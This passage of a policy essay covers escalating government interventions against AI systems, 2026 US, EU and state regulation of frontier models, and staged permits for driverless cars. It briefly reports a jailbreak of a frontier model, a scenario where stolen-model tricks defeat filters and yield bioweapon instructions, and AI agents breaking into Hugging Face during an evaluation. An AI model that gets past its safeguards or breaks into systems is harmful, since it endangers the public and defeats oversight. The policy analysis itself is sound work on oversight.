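An escalating sequence of interventions for AI systems could have eight steps. Most of the technical measures come from a list that O'Brien and colleagues wrote for developers. An outside overseer would need authority under a contract or a law to require these measures.

| Step | What it needs | Whom it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information request | Complete logs that the overseer can check | Developer's staff; users whose data is in the logs |
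| 2. Corrective plan | A named fault, a deadline and a test of the repair | Developer's engineers; users still exposed to the fault |
| 3. Extra testing | Access with safeguards on and off, skilled testers and computing power | Whoever pays; users still exposed |
| 4. Frozen expansion | Caps on customers, tasks and permissions | Customers still waiting; the developer's growth |
| 5. Narrower use | Switches for single tools or tasks, and knowledge of who the customers are | Customers who need the blocked function |
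| 6. Rollback | An earlier version or stage that still works and lacks the fault | Customers who built on the newer version or lose access |
| 7. Suspension | A tested way to cut access, and fallbacks for essential services | Every customer, some of them severely |
| 8. Withdrawal | Control of every copy, including those of cloud partners and the developer itself | Every customer permanently; staff and investors |

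The first three steps leave the system running as before and place little burden on the developer. By the calculation above, that makes waiting attractive, so these steps should be short or run at the same time. For instance, the overseer could demand the logs within three days and a corrective plan within ten, start its own tests in the meantime, and freeze expansion on day 14 unless it decides otherwise and publishes its reasons. Making the freeze the default raises *q* because the overseer no longer needs courage to act.

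A freeze has to cover how customers use an agent as well as how many customers there are, because an existing customer can give it a thousand times as many tasks or connect it to a bank account. O'Brien and colleagues suggest capping how many requests a model accepts and how many applications can be built on it. Those caps would hold the overseer's exposure steady while it investigates.

Narrower use is often the best of the eight interventions because it can remove the danger and keep most of the benefit. The overseer of the invented payment agent could have barred it from paying any account whose details had recently changed, instead of taking it away from 180 organisations. People would have had to handle those payments by hand, which is annoying but much less disruptive than losing the agent.

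Switching off one function works only if the fault is confined to that function and the developer has built a switch for it. If the cause is unclear, rolling back to an older version is safer, as long as that version does not share the fault. Developers retire old models to save computing power, so somebody has to pay to keep the last good version ready. Customers also need to test their software against it in advance.

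Suspension gets harder the longer a system has been in use. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to depend on either. A hospital that has used a model for two years probably does depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and such customers agree on fallbacks beforehand, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and write the possibility of a shutdown into their contracts. Without these preparations, suspending the model could hurt patients more than the fault does, which lowers *q*.

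A developer can still use a model internally after withdrawing it from the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a system that no customer could buy, so a withdrawal order has to specify whether internal use must stop too. The order should probably not require the developer to destroy the model immediately, because investigators may need a sealed copy to find out what went wrong.

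### When to skip steps

The overseer should consider how much harm could happen while each step is under way. The payment agent was losing at most €100,000 every three months, so waiting six weeks for the corrective plan could lose about €50,000. That was a reasonable risk to take to find out whether the company could repair the fault. If the same agent could move €50 million in a single payment, the overseer should block large payments before investigating.

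O'Brien and colleagues imagine a more extreme case. Attackers use a leaked model to find tricks that defeat a stronger model's filters, and the stronger model begins to produce dangerous instructions, including a way to make rabies spread through the air. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It removes the model for everyone at once, because each gentler step would leave a route to the same instructions. For harms that take seconds, such as the theft of a model's weights, O'Brien and colleagues would let software impose the restriction automatically.

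Dishonesty by the developer is another reason to skip steps. Information requests and corrective plans both depend on what the developer tells the overseer. If the developer has falsified its logs, a request for more logs achieves nothing, and the overseer should move to a step whose effect it can observe directly, such as a freeze or suspension.

If a fault returns in the next version, intervention should also resume at the step where it left off. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow the rule "forgive, but never forget" from the political theorist Robert Goodin. Applied here, it gives the developer a fresh start only on new problems.

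Skipping steps will sometimes mean suspending a harmless system. The overseer can limit the disruption by making an emergency suspension short, say 72 hours, and requiring evidence to extend it. It should also keep the suspension separate from any penalty, so that a developer who reports a danger early does not feel punished for it. This partly answers Yeung's objection. The overseer would choose where to start on the ladder based on the severity of the possible harm, regardless of the developer's manner, and would then move up or down depending on how well the developer cooperates.

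## Government powers over AI models and their use in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, three days after the general release of one of them, Fable 5. The government skipped most of the steps in any orderly process of escalation. The withdrawal ended after 18 days, on easier terms than officials had first demanded.

### June 2026

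Earlier that month, on 2 June, President Trump had signed a much milder measure, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Agencies were to devise a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models had crossed the threshold. Developers could then offer the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with officials.

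The order ruled out any compulsory licence, so a developer could give the government access to its model for 30 days, be told that the NSA considered it dangerous, and still release it the next day. Just Security, a legal analysis site, points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a licence without an existing statute, which the order did not rely on, or a new one from Congress.

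Agencies had until 1 August to design the review. By then the government had already intervened twice in stronger ways.

The first case began with a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for vetted users. Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify taking the models away from everyone.

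The government then sent an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if nothing crosses a border. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the directive gave no details of the danger. Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everybody.

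The fault had little to do with nationality, because an American can use a jailbreak as easily as anyone else. A better-targeted order would have required Anthropic to block the suspect requests until it had fixed the fault, but the government had no law designed for that. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), concludes that AI companies now need to consider controls that identify their users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept both models running for Americans, but those users could still have used the jailbreak.

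White House officials at first told WIRED that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. By the rule of three, no amount of testing could provide that guarantee.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the remaining restrictions. Anthropic said it had added a safeguard against the reported jailbreak, and it began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The condition for restoring access had narrowed from preventing all jailbreaks to fixing one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in a letter that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

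In the second case, also on 26 June, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of vetted partners, which it did not name. The government had requested this limit, but not ordered it, after OpenAI showed it the models and launch plans. TechCentral reported that OpenAI called the limit a short-term step towards wider availability in the coming weeks, but neither side publicly identified a fault in the models or a condition for ending the limit.

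OpenAI had not planned any such restriction. But Anthropic had just refused a request and lost both models worldwide, so OpenAI had reason to expect an order if it refused too. Ayres and Braithwaite had predicted that a severe final step would make milder ones work, but they also held that regulators should tell firms what the intermediate steps were. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

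### The unpublished rulebook

Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August to clear up confusion about it. A month later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework. The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

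A developer outside the process therefore cannot look up how capable a model has to be to draw the government's attention. The public has never seen the evidence against Fable 5. Nobody has published what happens to a company that declines the review, or to one whose model does badly in it.

A published test of hacking skill would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass or fail it at will, which justifies classifying the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold. The list of possible steps doesn't need the same secrecy, because attackers couldn't use it and companies need it to know the consequences of refusing.

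### Was the suspension worth it?

The US government acted within three days of Fable 5's release, unlike the regulators of Credit Suisse and the 737 MAX, who held off too long. The fourth premise of the argument for staged deployment, that the overseer acts, was therefore true in this case.

The fifth premise, that the action changes the outcome, is more doubtful. Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. If that is right, losing access to Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of any important capability.

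Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government may have known more than it told the company. The government's worry also had some basis, since the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of the same model in a short test. The strongest evidence against a grave danger is that officials first demanded protection against every jailbreak but then settled for a fix to one, even though Anthropic expected people to find others.

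The order's drawbacks are easier to see. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued the government and called the harm to its developers in Canada "existential". A bipartisan group of four House members demanded to know the order's legal basis. A 72-hour limit on emergency suspensions would have required the government to produce its evidence by 15 June or let the models return while it investigated.

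### The September accord

After a summer of hacking by AI agents, and after Amodei, Altman and other AI leaders had called for slower development, the White House chose a gentler instrument. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) The text, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), contains four commitments. Each company will:

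- run internal controls on its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking those controls;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

The accord contained no dates, but the government and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. CNA (2026) quotes the White House's account of them. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for monitoring models and keeping them out of systems they should not enter. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place and "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance.

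The accord does not penalise companies that miss these dates. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) notes that it includes no penalties or means of enforcement, and does not say who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The published account of the December meeting adds no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A consumer or investor might sue over a false public promise, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to aim for a target.

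Like other tasks with deadlines, these five are easy to check, but completing them is weak evidence of safety. None requires a model to pass a test or limits a release. Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps meet the auditing commitment with the evaluators they already host, since the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator".

Still, the accord holds companies that had agreed to much less outside scrutiny, such as xAI, to the same short list of commitments as Anthropic. It also says it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law. A task force of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). By then, at the start of February, the last deadline will have just passed and officials will know which companies have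 missed any.

### Europe and the states

The European Union has the most complete set of escalating powers in force. Article 91 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 allows the Commission to test the model or appoint experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code. The Commission can also use this power to investigate an EU-wide risk, especially after a warning from an independent scientific panel.

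Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to fix a model, reduce its risk, or, as a last step, restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the developer and instead accept binding commitments, in effect a corrective plan. A developer that refuses access or ignores a required measure can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

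These powers apply to models on the European market. The Commission could remove a model from that market, but the developer could still sell it elsewhere. The Commission has much less power over a model that never leaves a laboratory in California.

California relies on disclosure. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has made large developers publish their safety frameworks and tell the state about critical incidents. A similar law in New York, the RAISE Act, will apply from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York will allow 72 hours.

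Incidents as defined in state AI laws may come too late to serve as warnings. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with a federal draft from June and finds that the state definitions largely depend on actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property. They also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face would have met these definitions, since it injured nobody and began during an evaluation.

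California may go further. Its November proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Proposals in Congress

Three broad bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

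The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In that version, described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the government would license independent organisations to assess companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A better training method can produce a stronger model below such a limit, a weakness Kaplan also found in limits on pretraining loss. Trahan released a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

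Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The commerce secretary could block a model that looked unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a stated level of human oversight, which would allow it to forbid fully automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate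 danger.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The table compares these proposals with the powers governments already have.

| Power | Who tests | What triggers action | Steps available | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Nobody has to | A judgment about national security | A bar on foreign users, lifted in part or in full | Commerce Department, in effect |
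| EU AI Act | Developers; the Commission can too | Missing information, a suspected breach or a scientific panel's warning | Information request, tests, required repairs, restriction, withdrawal or recall, fines | The Commission, within the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | A missing or broken safety framework, or an unreported incident | Fines | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers | Much the same as in California | Fines | Nobody |
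| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | A dangerous model; in the July version, an imminent catastrophic risk | Audits, suspension or restriction, penalties | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Any planned release of an advanced model | Approval or refusal | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | A missed federal standard, or a serious and immediate danger | Limits on growth in capabilities, required human oversight, penalties, emergency orders | Commerce secretary |
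| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody has to | A reported incident outside testing | Slowdown or shutdown, daily fines | Homeland Security, for systems already on offer |

The fines differ widely relative to a large company's sales. A company with $40 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, about every 13 minutes. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $1.2 billion, or 11 days of sales. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine it $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, compared with daily sales of about $110 million. These comparisons use sales, not profits, and a court could enforce the order by other means, but a company that expected to win its case might well keep a popular model running in the meantime.

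The AI Kill Switch Act also fails to cover the kind of incident its sponsors most wanted power over. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies only to systems offered to outsiders and to incidents outside structured testing, and the break-in met neither condition.

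The SAFE AI Act would do the most to close that gap, because its evaluators could examine a model before anyone in the company used it. Its main weakness is that, although the emergency power would start almost at once, most of the rest would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the evaluators' regime would begin around September 2028. Anthropic took only five months to go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. For a year and a half, the government would be able to stop a model but would have few of the tests it needed to decide when to do so, which was roughly its position in June.

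Passage is uncertain too. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and some Republicans share their worries about AI, but the fight will be hard, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), partly because Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

### Who should decide?

Hardly anyone has defended the June events as a model for the future. The disagreements are about what should replace them.

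OpenAI accepts testing before release but objects to officials approving customers one by one. It did not want that to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), and Altman wrote that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI argued that such approval keeps useful tools from developers, businesses, security specialists and foreign partners. It is right that approval restricts access, but letting AI companies choose their customers would again favour large clients, as Project Glasswing did.

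Amodei wants the government to have the power to block AI models, subject to a legal process. In June he proposed compulsory tests by outside organisations for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself. Governments could block a model that failed, much as the FAA can refuse to certify an airliner. His November proposals added risk assessments before training or internal use, and possibly a 60- to 90-day wait before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar replies that slowing down is not enough and that Congress should ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

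Anthropic's lobbying has been more cautious than its chief executive's essays. A draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that the bill might even make blocking the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. The November proposals may mark a real change of position, but that should be judged by which bill text the company supports.

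Other critics worry most about what a president could do with such a power. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including limits on what a model may say. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the action against Fable 5 was partly political, since the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. The request to OpenAI two weeks later fits that explanation less well, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing the evidence.

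Critics with very different politics agree that the present system is not voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order the start of an involuntary approval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) described the framework as voluntary in name only. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also treats the result as licensing in practice. They are right about how it works for the largest companies, which now know that they can lose a product if they refuse. But the system differs from ordinary licensing, where a licence holder can usually read the conditions of its licence and appeal if it loses the licence.

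A statute could supply those conditions, along with written reasons, time limits and court review, but it would not by itself remove the risk of political misuse. All three broad bills would have the Commerce Department decide whether to block a model. That department ran the June suspension, and the president can dismiss its secretary. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, a secretary acting for political reasons would at least have to contradict the findings of independent testers. The SAFE AI Act would give its evaluators better access than either of those bills, but they would work for the government, which also decides how to act on their findings.

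## Driverless cars: staged permits for an AI system on public roads

Driverless cars in California are the most complete working example of staged AI deployment. The state publishes what a company must show before each stage and what can lead to the loss of its permission, while the US federal government keeps the equivalent terms for frontier models secret. By September 2025, cars run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, were making over a million passenger trips a month in the state.

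### The permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits, which a company has to earn in order. The requirements for ordinary cars come from the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the state adopted in April 2026.

| Permit | Who is at the wheel | What the company must show first |
|---|---|---|
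| Testing with a safety driver | A trained person who can take over at any moment | Trials under controlled conditions, $5 million of financial cover and a safety case |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, data on crashes, hard braking and system failures, a link to remote staff and a safety case |
| Deployment | Nobody | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, a year of crash and stoppage data and a safety case |

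A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. Each permit also limits where and when the cars may drive. To deploy on a new type of road, in a new area, at new hours or at speeds more than 15 miles an hour higher, a company must first complete 25,000 more test miles and update its safety case. New driving software is not on the list of changes that need approval, so a company can replace the software in all its cars without returning to an earlier stage.

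The DMV does not allow fares during testing. To carry passengers for money, a company with a deployment permit also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission has its own two stages, a pilot without fares and then paid service (CPUC, 2026). It can take much longer than the DMV. The DMV approved a larger area for Waymo, including San Diego, on 21 November 2025. Waymo asked the commission in *Advice Letter 0004* to approve a new passenger safety plan for that area, and the commission did so on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval.

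Fifty thousand miles is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, cars that cause no injuries over that distance could still have an injury rate almost 80 times that of human drivers. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week. At that rate, they would cover the required distance in about four hours. The mileage requirement keeps out companies that have hardly tested their cars. Beyond that, the decision depends on how well DMV staff, with outside experts if they want them, can judge a safety case.

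### What companies must report

The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve driverless cars before they go on the road. It collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order a recall, which for these cars usually means a software update. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 218 injury crashes that companies have reported to NHTSA since 2021, seven of them with serious injuries, as well as two deaths.

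California requires the same crash reports and will continue to do so even if the federal government withdraws its order. Every three months, companies with a deployment permit must also report their mileage and each time a driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane and a person had to move it. A company with nothing to report must state that, so that nobody mistakes a missing report for a good record.

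The reports on stuck cars are new. The DMV used to learn about them from social media and the news. When the power failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 and traffic lights went dark, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The problem grows with the size of the fleet, and a dozen test cars with the same weakness would have caused little trouble. Companies must now answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and tell their cars to leave an area within two minutes of an official's request.

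Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can also issue a notice. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. The notice carries no set penalty, and according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear what the DMV will do with it.

### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 the utilities commission allowed it to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The only penalties the DMV could impose were suspending or revoking a permit. It chose to negotiate instead, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

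On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The pedestrian landed in the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Halving the fleet had reduced the number of cars that could do this but had not fixed the fault that caused it.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company accepted a federal consent order, a binding settlement under which it paid $1.5 million and submitted to closer reporting for at least two years. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business late that year, and Cruise never regained permission to drive without a person at the wheel.

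The fleet cut was a response to safety performance, and the consent order was a response to a lack of candour. The suspension was a response to both, because the DMV also judged the cars unsafe. General Motors itself decided to end the business, but the business had little to sell because it could not run driverless cars in its main market.

The software failure and the reporting failure need different remedies. Cruise could change its software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision, but no software update could assure the DMV that Cruise's next report would be complete. A regulator that depends on a company's reports cannot safely let the company's cars back on the road until it trusts those reports.

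### Restrictions short of suspension

By June 2026, the DMV had taken formal action against only one other company. In 2021 it revoked Pony.ai's driverless permit after a rounding error shut down a test car's driving system and the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. NHTSA accepted the company's repair of three vehicles as sufficient, but the DMV let Pony.ai return only about a year later, and only with safety drivers. Pony.ai lost its permit over one crash while it was still testing, whereas Cruise, whose commercial service had repeatedly obstructed emergency crews, negotiated a smaller fleet. Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected such uneven results from a regulator with only severe penalties.

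The DMV published a first draft of new rules in August 2024, proposed them formally in April 2025, revised them twice and adopted them on 28 April 2026. The new rules fill the gap that Cruise exposed. When a fault does not justify suspending a company's whole permit, the DMV can now reduce its fleet in a given area, close certain roads to it, limit its hours, bar it from driving in bad weather or require it to put a person back in its cars. The mileage requirements are also new. The old rules did not require a company to drive any set distance before moving to the next permit.

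The DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice. It can act immediately in certain cases, including an imminent hazard, which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. Misrepresenting safety information is a separate ground for immediate action, so a future order against a company like Cruise could specify whether the DMV acted because the cars were unsafe, because the company misrepresented safety information, or both.

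A company can demand a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. If the restriction took effect immediately, the hearing must take place within 21 days. To have the restriction lifted, the company must show with data that it has dealt with the fault, and the DMV must then lift it. Anthropic had none of these protections in June, when the government suspended access to Fable 5.

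The rules set no number of crashes, police notices or stuck cars at which the DMV must respond, so it could still wait to act for as long as it did with Cruise.

### Waymo on the freeway

The DMV used its new powers against Waymo within seven months. Waymo had begun offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. The following spring, its cars started driving into closed construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) counts at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, recalled 3,871 cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

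On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a different freeway. On 11 November the DMV declared Waymo's driverless freeway operations an imminent hazard and banned them across the state. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo must demonstrate "effective corrective actions" before the department will lift the ban, with evidence that its cars can recognise and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

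On the escalation ladder, this combines narrower use with rollback. Waymo's cars continue to carry passengers on ordinary streets. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the restriction applies to the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits, so Waymo can still test on freeways with a safety driver, as it did at the start.

The DMV acted six days after the first of the two November incidents, though neither had caused a collision or an injury. Many of the state AI laws, by contrast, define an incident largely by actual harm. But the DMV also let the cars back onto freeways in July with a fix that failed. The record does not show how much evidence the DMV had seen by then. Requiring the cars to complete a set number of construction zones with a safety driver would probably have exposed the problem more safely.

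### Are the cars safer than people?

Waymo compares its crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the cities where it operates. It reports 91 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* also cites the company's figure of 80 per cent fewer crashes that caused any injury. According to NPR, independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

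This is a comparison of records rather than an experiment. Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and easier roads would make them look safer. But people leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes human drivers look better than they are. Serious injuries are harder to leave out of the statistics, so the 91 per cent figure is less affected by underreporting, although it is based on fewer crashes. An advantage that large is unlikely to come only from the choice of roads.

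The figures are less informative about deaths and freeway driving. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and, at 2 million a week, would have reached about 140 million by the end of the year, about half of the 275 million miles without a death that a comparison with human drivers would need. The cars had also only just begun carrying passengers on freeways, so no one could have predicted problems in freeway construction zones from a good average on city streets.

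The number of crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. If each trip replaces one with a human driver, the rate is the better guide to safety. A regulator should look at the size of the fleet to judge how much harm an undiscovered fault could do.

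### A recall that may not have worked

A good average can also hide a specific fault. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses. In one case, a pupil had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after a media report of a similar case.

Waymo updated its software by 17 November. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports its chief safety officer's claim that the cars were now better than human drivers in this respect. In December, the company formally classified the update as a recall of over 3,000 cars. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, this time into the repair. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations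 happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

Waymo had a similar problem with floods. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars drove into a flooded road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company updated all 3,791 affected cars by the end of that day, which it could do because it owned them. In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

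These cases are a problem for the fifth premise, that the action changes the outcome. The overseer saw the fault and the company responded quickly, but some cars kept making the same mistake. NHTSA then took almost a year to ask formally whether the school-bus repair had worked. A better recall would include a date for checking the result. For example, the recall could have required Waymo to report every encounter with a stopped school bus for three months after the update.

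### Tesla and the Texas route

Tesla also removed human supervision in stages, but it chose the stages itself. Its robotaxis in Austin first ran with a safety monitor in the car, and in January 2026 the company began running a few without one. Off the Kuff's *Tesla sort of removes safety monitors from its robotaxis* quotes a report that a second Tesla was following those cars, which would mean the company had moved the monitor to another vehicle. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that by August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors.

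Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than a million by 3 September (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). A million miles is about a quarter of the nearly 4 million injury-free miles needed for a comparison with human drivers. NHTSA began investigating the company's new Cybercab one day after it launched in Austin.

Texas let Tesla start with a permit to run a ride-hailing company. A newer state law requires authorisation for driverless services, but it relies largely on the company's own statement that its cars meet the legal requirements. The law sets no minimum mileage. Armenio's *Tesla Cybercab faces a setback*, citing Reuters, reports that Tesla had logged only 562 test miles in California since 2016 and none since 2019. In March 2026, Tesla still lacked the approvals to run a driverless service there.

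The best argument for the Texas approach is that delaying safer cars also leads to injuries. If Waymo's figures are right, people in San Diego spent nine months riding with human drivers who were several times as likely to injure someone as Waymo's cars, while the second regulator considered a passenger safety plan. But this argument depends on knowing that the cars are safer, which nobody yet knows for a new company's cars, and Waymo's record isn't evidence about another company's software, such as Tesla's.

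Companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California and 237 in Texas since 2021, but these totals don't show which state is right because driverless cars have driven much more in California. Strict rules can push companies elsewhere. CarrierAtlas notes that Californian developers of driverless trucks had to test in states such as Texas because California offered them no clear legal route until this year. Strict rules can also protect people in other states. Waymo's construction-zone fault had appeared in Phoenix as well, and the company stopped its freeway rides across the country when California closed its freeways to Waymo's cars.

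### What carries over to general AI models

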